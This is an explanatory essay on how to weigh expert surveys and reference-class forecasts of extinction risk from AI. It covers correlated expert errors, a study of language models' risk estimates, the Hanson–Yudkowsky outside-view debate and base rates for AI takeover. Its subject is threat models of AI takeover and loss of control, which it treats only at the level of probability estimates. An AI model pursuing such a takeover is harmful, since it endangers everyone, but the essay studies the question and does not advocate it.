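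One expert's agreement with another can count as evidence even if the two have been in contact. Someone who studies a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none adds evidence, because they might have caught a mistake. Miller points out that scientists who argue together and divide up the work depend on each other heavily, and that we trust their conclusions more because of it. So it matters how a researcher came to a view on AI risk. If one researcher read the case for it, tried to refute it and failed, and another repeated a number they heard at a conference, a survey counts each as one response, although only the first is useful evidence.

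With numerical estimates, the loss from dependence can be calculated. Suppose each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

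| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

If the average correlation between respondents' errors is 0.2, AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents provide about as much evidence as five independent people. Surveying a million more would add almost no evidence, because the equivalent number of independent people can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is five here.

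The 0.2 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between errors in extinction estimates, and nobody can without knowing the true answer. A survey shows how far people's estimates differ, which reflects only the part of their error that they don't share. It can't detect the shared part, and averaging doesn't remove it. Still, it would be surprising if r were close to zero among people who attend the same conferences and read the same papers and posts. Goldman notes that specialists in one field very commonly take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few colleagues.

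Experts can also make the same error without copying one another. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, though most are caused by bacteria. Miller traces the mistake to several separate causes. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, standard physiology implied that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. Researchers could similarly come to agree on a low estimate of AI risk because some rely on the reputation of famous sceptics, some on their experience with weaker systems, and some on their employer's optimism.

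Language models are an extreme case of agreement without independence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers who had answered the same question. The models also agreed about the cause, with 88% of answers naming loss of control over AI.

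The 241 models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls, forecasters or the like. Counting their answers as 241 independent opinions would therefore overstate the evidence and make the matter look nearly settled. The answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If they also share an error of typically 10 points, the correlation between the models' errors is 10²/(10² + 4.6²), or about 0.83, and the 241 models count as about 1.2 independent opinions.

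The models' median is twice the 5% that humans gave to the same question, so the models must have drawn on more than that survey. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, also gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether capable models might have information about themselves that raises their estimates, but says the data can't show that they do. A good test would be to train a model without any published estimates and then ask it for one. In the meantime, people who ask a chatbot about the risk will hear of a consensus that human experts don't have, and if researchers are among them, future surveys will be less independent than past ones.

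### When experience produces skill

Psychologists seemed to contradict each other about how far professionals' judgement can be trusted. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained the conflict by the kinds of expert they had studied. Psychologists who found experts unimpressive had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who thought highly of experts had studied fields like physics, where the subject matter is stable. In his review, astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts did poorly.

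Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skills of people like fire commanders, expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive, because they have seen many sick babies and soon learned which ones were ill. Long-range political forecasters don't meet these conditions, and Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

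Experts have even less chance to learn from experience about AI extinction than about politics. Elections and wars recur, but no AI system has ever ended a civilisation, so researchers have had no chance to learn afterwards which signs mattered. The systems also change every few months. The feedback researchers do get might even mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was proud of predicting which patients would get typhoid, but who was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands. Similarly, if the danger only begins once systems are capable enough to escape control, developers who release many models without disaster might become confident for a bad reason. Somebody already convinced of the danger can make the opposite mistake and treat every strange result in a safety test as confirmation.

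This research applies only to intuition. Astronomers can predict an eclipse that nobody has seen without relying on intuition, because they calculate it from a well-tested theory. So the findings equally undermine one researcher's feeling that 5% is about right and another's feeling that the whole idea is silly, but not an argument whose steps other people can inspect. Kahneman and Klein add that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is reliable, which applies to Yampolskiy's 99% as much as to LeCun's zero.

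Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues more broadly that arguments from expert opinion are weak, because experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices and their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate. That can't be right about astronomers predicting eclipses, but estimates of p(doom) are the kind of judgement under uncertainty he describes.

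Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This result should no longer count as evidence against AI experts, because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that it came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace writes that Armstrong and Sotala agree.

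### Who is the relevant expert?

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are experts at some parts of their job and not others, which they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and auditors who are good with unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. This makes "AI expert" a doubtful label for someone estimating the chance of extinction, because each of Ines's four premises falls in a different group's area of expertise.

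| Premise | Who knows most about it | What they have to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at every kind of planning | Researchers who build models | Tests of each new model |
| It has aims its makers did not intend | AI safety researchers | Experiments on existing models |
| It takes control | Specialists in computer security, military strategy and politics | Past cyberattacks, coups and wars |
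| Everyone dies as a result | Scholars of pandemics, nuclear war and the collapse of societies | Past disasters, none of which killed everyone |

AI Impacts asked people from the top row of the table about the outcome of all four rows. Machine-learning researchers and safety researchers are both amateurs on whether a hostile AI could defeat the world's armies, or whether some people would survive on remote islands. Scholars of disaster know more about the bottom row, but the disasters they study involve no adversary that plans, so their knowledge may not apply well to AI.

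Goldman defines an expert in the strong sense as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. By that standard, nobody can yet identify an expert on AI extinction, because nobody can check whose beliefs are true. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and arguments well but may still reach the wrong conclusion. Safety researchers have the best claim to be experts in this weaker sense, since most respondents to Field's survey hardly knew the main argument for the risk.

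A more useful survey would ask each group only about its own row of the table. Builders would estimate how soon AI will surpass people at planning, safety researchers would assume that it will and estimate the chance of unintended aims, and so on. The answers would still contain errors, but each estimate would come from someone who had studied the question.

### Who joins the field, and what they stand to gain

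Worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, and this alone can produce agreement. Suppose that among 1,000 equally well-informed students, 900 put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 30%. Half of the worried students go into AI safety, along with 10 of the others. The median estimate is 1% among the original students but 30% among the 60 who enter the field, even though nobody has learned anything new.

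Builders are also self-selected, in two ways that bias their views of the risk in opposite directions. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to become AI experts, which biases forecasts towards early dates, and expecting very powerful AI soon is one reason to expect more danger. But people who think the technology could kill everyone are presumably less willing to build it, so builders will tend to be less worried. The best remedy for both effects is to look at people who changed their minds after they entered a field. A safety researcher who started out sceptical, or a builder who started out relaxed and became alarmed, provides stronger evidence than one who has always thought the same.

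Money may also bias what experts conclude. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap might be innocent, for example if companies paid to study only their most promising drugs, but it is large enough that a reader would want to know who paid. Employees of AI companies have salaries, often shares, and a belief that they are doing good work, all of which are easier to keep if the risk is low. Safety researchers have interests too, since their grants and standing depend on the danger being real. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to attract funding, and that novices will struggle to detect this.

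Miller's requirement of diversity is meant to address this problem. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The studies haven't changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of why they agree. AI research has trouble meeting the requirement even in universities. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants the field's leading academic conference to organise expert consensus, but concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry funding. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

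Critics of AI companies often say that talk of extinction is marketing, because it makes the product sound very powerful and encourages strict regulation that would burden smaller competitors. The test is whether the speaker would give the same warning if the risk were negligible. A chief executive with models to sell might, so such a warning should count as weak evidence. But the executive's motives are mixed, because calling the company's own product dangerous also invites restrictions and lawsuits.

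The charge is much weaker against others who give the same warning. Most of AI Impacts' respondents had no frontier model to sell. Coxon resigned before issuing his warning. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, when there was no AI industry to promote. The same test applies to reassurance. A company would call its product safe whether or not it was, and an investor in AI like Andreessen has an obvious interest in a p(doom) of 0%. Finding a motive only removes the testimony as evidence. If all the executives' warnings turned out to be advertising, Ruth would be back where she was before she heard them, with no new reason to think the risk is low.

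### What climate scientists have

People who want governments to act on AI sometimes compare it with climate change. Opponents of government action sometimes answer that AI has nothing like the climate consensus, and they are right about that. The claim that humans are warming the planet meets Miller's conditions about as well as any in science.

The scientific consensus on human-caused climate change rests on tested theory. John Tyndall measured in 1859 how carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat radiation, and Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much a change in carbon dioxide would alter the Earth's temperature. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a model in which more carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Instruments have since recorded the warming and cooling pattern that the model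 predicted for carbon dioxide.

Thermometers on land and at sea, satellites, shrinking glaciers, rising seas and ocean heat content all show warming, and the mix of carbon isotopes in the air shows that the extra carbon comes largely from fossil fuels. A fault in one type of instrument wouldn't affect the others.

People with the motive and the money to refute the claim have also tried for decades and failed. In the 1990s satellite records seemed to show little warming, until researchers found errors in them, including one caused by the satellites slowly losing height. Around 2011 Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the published temperature records, reanalysed them with a new team and found the same warming.

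Climate scientists also have a procedure for stating what they agree on. According to Bommasani, governments and organisations nominate experts to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and its bureau picks authors for their expertise and for a spread of countries, institutions and disciplines. The authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting, followed by several rounds of outside review. Where they can't agree, they say so in fixed terms tied to ranges of probability.

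AI risk has some of this. Researchers have found regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and its performance, they can run experiments on how models behave, and critics have attacked the case for extinction risk for years. But no tested theory yet links those experiments to extinction. The lines of evidence mostly bear on Ines's first two premises, and no observation comparable to the cooling stratosphere has yet distinguished between the two sides' views. Although 96 experts contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bommasani classes it as a summary of evidence and finds no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC, but he considers its function still unclear.

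Comparing the climate consensus with p(doom) estimates is a little unfair, because it sets an established cause in one field against a worst case in the other. Climate scientists agree that humans are causing the warming, but they have no similar agreement on the probability that it will lead to the collapse of civilisation, which would be the closer parallel to p(doom). The AI claim closest to the climate consensus would be narrower, for instance that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will pursue the intended aims.

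### What disagreement implies

Disagreement among experts doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the example of a plane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. You wouldn't treat the lack of consensus as a reason to board. The article is discussing how soon human-level AI might arrive, but the example also applies to extinction risk.

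The analogy with aircraft engineers somewhat overstates the expertise of AI researchers. Aircraft engineers have examined many planes and learned from many crashes, so worry among a minority of them would be strong evidence of danger. AI researchers have no such experience of extinction, which weakens the reassurance from the other 70% as much as it weakens the minority's warning.

Suppose Ruth divides the experts into a camp that puts the risk at 10% and a camp that puts it at one in a million, and has no idea which to trust. A simple average of the two gives 5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 0.03%. The choice of method changes her answer by a factor of 150, which is a good reason not to take either number very seriously. Yet even the lower result is more than 300 times the more optimistic camp's figure. If she averaged the probabilities with unequal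 weights, she would have to give the more worried camp less than 1% of the weight to get below 0.1%.

Likewise, someone who is 99% sure of extinction has to explain why the many informed people who think it unlikely deserve almost no weight. There may be a good explanation in either case, such as a flaw that one side has found in the other's argument, but the disagreement itself doesn't provide one.

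## What is the outside view, and when does it work?

Omar doesn't have to decide which experts to trust, because he counts past cases instead of opinions. His method has a good reputation from forecasts of things like railway costs and homework, and people on both sides of the AI debate appeal to it. They have long argued about whether it also works for AI.

### The textbook committee

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a group in Israel on a high-school course in judgement and decision-making. After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long it would take to deliver a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years.

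He then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox could think of quite a few. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's group slightly below average. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, these answers shocked everyone, including Fox, whose own guess a few minutes earlier had been as hopeful as the others'. The group carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

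Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke" and doesn't offer it as evidence for the method. He uses the story to explain how sensible people went wrong. They extrapolated from two chapters that were easier than the rest and written when enthusiasm was highest, and they left out the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that later delayed them. Nobody could have foreseen any particular setback, but if a project faces ten possible setbacks, each with an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The other teams' completion times already included the delays from such setbacks.

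Kahneman and Amos Tversky first called the two ways of thinking the internal and external approaches. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" appear in Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* argues that decision makers neglect the statistics of the past because they tend to see each problem as unique.

### From a class of cases to a forecast

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) sets out a procedure for making forecasts, using the example of a publisher's expert estimating how many copies a new book will sell.

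1. Choose the class. It could be books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardback novels. A broad class offers plenty of data but may have little in common with this book, while a narrow one fits better but contains few cases.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes. In the example, books in the class sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Place the case. Going by the manuscript, the expert thinks this book will sell 12,000.
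4. Adjust for how well such impressions predict sales. (Kahneman and Tversky count this as two steps.) The expert believes they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. That gives a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the forecast keeps 60% of the gap between the impression and the average:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

An expert who picked the better seller only half the time would have a predictability of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book, while one who was never wrong could stick with 12,000. So the procedure does use the details of the case, which people often assume it ignores, and weights them by how well they have predicted outcomes.

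The same reasoning applies to the range around a forecast. If predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, the range for one book should be about 92% as wide as the range for the whole class (√(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92). A moderately well-informed forecaster should therefore be almost as uncertain as someone who knows only the class.

Omar has done only the first half of this. His one case in twenty corresponds to the 4,000 copies. He would still have to say how AI differs from his twenty cases of stronger groups meeting weaker ones, and how well judgements of that kind have predicted such outcomes before. Nobody has a record from which to estimate that predictive accuracy. If he sets it at zero, he stays at 5% whatever he learns about AI, and if he sets it at one, his twenty cases no longer affect his estimate.

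Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had evaluated the procedure systematically, and that many problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. An expert on such a problem has only the details of the case to go on. Sometimes changing the question makes a comparison possible. For example, the percentages by which two novel products overran their budgets can be compared even if their development costs can't.

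They also considered an objection that is important for extinction risk. The procedure keeps forecasts near the average, so it will almost never predict an unprecedented outcome. They accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional, which is usually a serious mistake. A publisher can survive missing a bestseller, but failing to predict extinction would be worse than any number of false alarms. That is a reason to take precautions even when the probability is low, but not a reason to think the probability is higher.

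### Where the method has worked

Some of the clearest evidence for the outside view comes from experiments in which people predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could destroy humanity, describes several in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before. In another experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so the detailed planning made the forecasts worse.

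Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a planning tool called reference class forecasting. *The outside view*, a teaching chapter by Jason Collins, draws on Flyvbjerg's database of past projects, in which passenger numbers on new railways fell short of forecasts by an average of 51%. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes how the British government used such records. Rail promoters had to add 40% to the basic cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

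An early use of the outside view was to estimate the cost of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a 25% allowance, for a total of about £320 million. Based on the reference class, the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh later merged parts of two planned lines into one, which opened in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The figures aren't directly comparable because the route changed, but the outside view had at least moved the estimate in the right direction.

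The American Planning Association has encouraged planners since 2005 to use the method alongside their traditional ones. More recently, researchers applied it to a multibillion-dollar rail project, which they called the "A-Train" to keep it confidential. According to strategy+business' *Looking Outside*, simple statistics about similar ventures gave a very different assessment from the official forecast. The reason to prefer the statistical assessment is that official forecasts for such projects have so often been wrong in the same direction.

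Philip Tetlock's research extends the evidence from projects to politics. In his long study of political experts, simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent rates of change would continue, made more accurate forecasts than the specialists. In a later forecasting tournament, his team found that about an hour of training improved people's accuracy by roughly a tenth. The training included looking for comparison classes, but it also covered other techniques, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the outside view.

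In all these successes, many past cases closely resembled the new one, and somebody had recorded, or could at least remember, how they turned out. In the project forecasts, people were also known to underestimate time and cost, so they could use past results to work out how much to raise their estimates.

Nobody knows whether people who take the inside view overestimate or underestimate extinction risk, and the research on planning doesn't settle the question. A detailed story of an AI takeover, like a detailed shopping plan, can make a chain of doubtful steps feel likely, so that people put the risk too high. But people also underestimate how many different things can go wrong, as the textbook committee did, and this leads them to put the risk too low.

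### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson was among the first to apply the outside view to forecasts about AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's opinion that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view when people use both with equal skill. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones have taken.

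Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), written for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, proposes a reference class for the arrival of human-level AI. It divides human history into three periods of roughly steady growth, measuring the first two by population and the third by economic output.

| Growth mode | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – |
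| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times |

The last row divides 15 years by 250 and by 60. Hanson's article gives "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from its figures. Hanson also counts nine doublings of the economy under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so another transition might already be overdue. He thinks the most likely cause is machines as capable as people, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap artificial workers would affect almost everything.

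None of this gives a probability of extinction. Hanson argues separately that robots would be unlikely to exterminate us if they were well integrated into the economy. He writes that short people don't conspire to murder tall people because the two groups trade, befriend and marry each other, while wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups. This argument is about what causes wars, so a reader could accept the growth modes and still reject it.

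Hanson warned in 2008 that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, partly because reasoning from the inside lets them show off what they know. This annoyed Yudkowsky, and his 2010 post is largely a reply to it. He accepts the outside view for predicting when a student will hand in homework. If the student has repeatedly handed in work one day early, the next assignment is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, because the same habits and pressures are at work each time. The invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI aren't draws from the same barrel in that sense, and there are only two or three earlier transitions in any case.

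He objects that a pattern is a good guide only while its causes stay the same, and that very capable AI would change the causes of economic growth. Elsewhere in the debate he gave the example of computer chips, which have improved at a fairly steady rate for decades. Human engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend. If artificial engineers thinking a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, however long the old rate had lasted.

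Yudkowsky also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. One writer on the same forum had grouped AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with the growth modes. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, which suggest that things won't go on as before. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

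Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was still doing so. He also denied that a sharp line separates the inside and outside views. He argued that all forecasts use abstractions and should be judged by how well grounded those abstractions are. In his account, an outside view uses fairly visible features that many people have found useful, such as growth rates, while an inside view uses features hidden within the process and links them in longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky's argument relies on the abstractions "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and Hanson wanted to know what they leave out and how well other people's forecasts based on them had done.

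Hanson put the chance that his own pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it did.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about authority. Two transitions can suggest that something similar might happen again, but they can't justify as much confidence as data from hundreds of railways. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* adds that the planning fallacy is a reason only to correct for a known bias, not a general reason to trust extrapolated trends. But Hanson's question about track records is fair, and Yudkowsky's preferred method, reasoning about causes to reach "weak, vague predictions", doesn't have a better one. Showing that the growth modes are a poor guide doesn't strengthen the case for expecting an AI takeover.

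Hanson's own forecasts show how much the outside view depends on the choice of reference class. When he used past growth modes as the class, they suggested that a great transition might be overdue. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he instead compared the current AI boom with earlier ones and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The boom has since gone much further than those did, which counts against the second forecast.

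### Five remarks about AI risk

By 2021, people were using "outside view" to mean much more than comparison with a reference class. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who studies AI, had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he recommended that they stop using the term. He had heard it applied to trends, surveys of experts, corrections for bias, gut feelings about what is likely and the sense that an idea is too weird. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His lists of what people call outside views and inside views both include the same model of when powerful AI will arrive.

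Kokotajlo thinks each of these ways of thinking has its place, but he objects that the others get undeserved credit from the reputation of reference class forecasting. He quotes someone who argued that we must use the outside view on AI takeoff precisely because nobody has ever seen one. He says this is backwards, because the method would work much better if we had seen many.

Base rates and analogies are especially easy to confuse because both start from past cases. To find a base rate, you state a rule for which cases count, include every case that fits, whether or not it supports your view, and count the outcomes. To draw an analogy, you pick one or a few cases because they resemble the new one. An analogy can show that something is possible or suggest how it might happen, but it can't show how often it happens. Omar's twenty cases fall between the two. If he chose them because they came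 to mind, his 5% is an analogy expressed as a percentage. Reclassifying a single case would also change the figure to zero or 10%.

Here are five remarks that people make about AI risk, sorted by the kind of reasoning they use.

| Remark | Kind of reasoning | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "People always predict doom" | Base rate, if somebody does the counting | A full list of comparable warnings and how each turned out |
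| "We wiped out weaker species, so AI will wipe us out" | Loose analogy | Evidence that the same causes would operate |
| "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more" | Deference | Evidence that researchers can judge this risk |
| "AI has improved steadily for years, so it will soon outclass us" | Trend extrapolation | Evidence that whatever drives the trend will continue |
| "It sounds like science fiction" | Plain scepticism | A record of how often strange-sounding forecasts come true |

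Only the first could be supported by the track record of reference class forecasting, and the version people usually give isn't. A commenter in the discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* argues more carefully that people predicted hundreds or thousands of technologies would make things worse, that nearly all of those claims turned out to be exaggerated or false, and that alarm about AI very probably will too. This argument has the right form, but the commenter hasn't listed the technologies or counted the warnings. Warnings that a machine would eliminate jobs or spoil the countryside also belong in a different class from warnings of extinction. And a warning can count as exaggerated even when the technology does great harm, if the harm is less than critics feared.

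Even with a proper count, the last two steps of the procedure would remain. Someone would have to judge whether the warnings about AI differ from the usual ones, for example because many of them come from people who build the technology, and whether past warnings that differed in the same way were right more often. The same commenter notes that the dispute comes down to how special AI is compared with other technologies, which a count of old warnings can't settle.

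The other four remarks need support of their own. A steady trend can be excellent evidence over a few years, but it becomes poor evidence once its causes change. Scepticism about strange ideas saves a lot of time, but it would once have led most people to wrongly dismiss the idea of landing on the moon.

Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One reviewer replied that people misuse plenty of good concepts, and said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgement. Another still found it helpful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms, as long as nobody assumes that the first is "Backed By Science". Kokotajlo called the more moderate advice sensible but stood by his own.

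The original evidence applies quite directly to one forecast about AI, which is when safety research will finish. Companies that plan to make very capable AI safe before they build it are relying on that research to finish on time, and Kahneman and Tversky singled out scientists as notoriously prone to underestimate how long their projects will take. Omar could use that record to predict that the safety work will run late. He would then have to apply the same correction to the companies' plans for building the AI, and the risk depends on which of the two runs later.

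## What do reference classes say about AI extinction?

Omar's 5% came from twenty cases in which a far more capable group or species met a weaker one. An AI far more capable than people would belong in that class, but it would also belong among inventions, commercial products and things that people say could end the world. Disasters are common in some of these classes and unknown in others, so Omar's answer depends on which class he chooses.

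### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics apply to him, but one implies that he should stay away and the other that he should go, and neither shows which he should follow.

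Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who went to Madeira. If nobody kept records of them, the rule gives no way to choose between the two broader classes. AI poses a similar problem because the narrowest class that fits it, civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves, has no recorded members. Every broader class leaves out something that might matter.

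Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that people who treat p(doom) as a degree of belief still face the reference class problem, even though a belief doesn't have to equal any frequency. Someone who accepts any coherent set of beliefs escapes the problem but has no reason to prefer 5% to 95%. If they want their beliefs to reflect how often similar events happen, they have to say which events count as similar. Hájek's own solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Smith has one probability of recovering given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and he needn't have an unconditional probability as well. In the same way, Omar's 5% is a probability of extinction given that AI resembles his twenty cases, and he can't use it to work out whether AI does resemble them.

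Insurers face the reference class problem with every driver and still make money, partly because they make many predictions at once, whereas AI extinction is a single case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can keep the problem small across a large set of predictions but can't solve it for any individual case.

### Six classes and their rates

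In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collects as many reference classes as possible and compares them. He sorts dozens of historical rates into six classes and uses them to estimate the chance that an AI that is superhuman in all areas causes human extinction, and the share of humanity's resources that it ends up controlling. The table gives his figures for the first fifty years. The averages are arithmetic means that use his weights.

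| Class | What he counted | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Species lost after humans or invasive mammals arrived; land and living matter that humans took over | 0 to 67%, average 6.7% | average 6% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0 to 0.06%, average 0.005% | – |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that could have looked able to end humanity | 0.6% to 6.3%, average 3.9% | average 14% |
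| States and firms | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | – | average 20% |
| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems of cars, drugs and meat | almost 0 to 59%, average 2.3% | – |
| Existing AI systems | Deaths in reported AI incidents; work that machines could do | 0 to 0.1%, average 0.07% | average 31% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the first class, which is the closest to Omar's. About half of all species of large land animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk of extinction from AI. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have never wiped out a species. If the arrival of AI is like the arrival of a great ape chosen at random, the risk is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. If it is like the arrival of any of about 450 primate species, the risk falls to 0.11%. Someone who expects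 AI to be to us what we were to the mammoth will use the 50% figure.

The choice of victims matters as much. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, equal to less than 2% of the 29,400 species it evaluated. The large animals died out over a longer period, but humans were the cause in both cases. It isn't obvious which victims people resemble. Humans have a large range, a large population and a varied diet, which protect a species according to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). But they also have big bodies and breed slowly, traits that the paper says sometimes go with a higher risk.

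Speed is also a problem, because humans took thousands of years to do this damage. If AI spread at the same pace, it would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. Freitas-Groff therefore considers another version, in which AI does as much computing in fifty years as all the humans of earlier millennia did, and so has time to do all the damage. We can't tell from historical data which version is right.

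The most useful finding in this class may be the difference in extinction rates between continents. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of the large animals died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where humans or their ancestors had lived for much longer. Freitas-Groff sees an analogy with the fear that AI will become superhuman too quickly for people to adapt. The comparison is only suggestive, because the climate and the animals also differed between continents, but it gives a reason to care about the speed of AI progress that doesn't depend on choosing a base rate.

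Known extinction threats give by far the lowest figures. The highest of these is for bioterrorism, at 1 in 89,000 a year, or about 0.06% over fifty years, and it is extrapolated from much smaller attacks to one that kills eight billion people. The argument for using this class is that human extinction is hard to bring about by any means. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) says a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. One objection is that a hostile AI might seek out survivors, unlike an asteroid. Freitas-Groff accepts this and expects the figures to be too low for AI.

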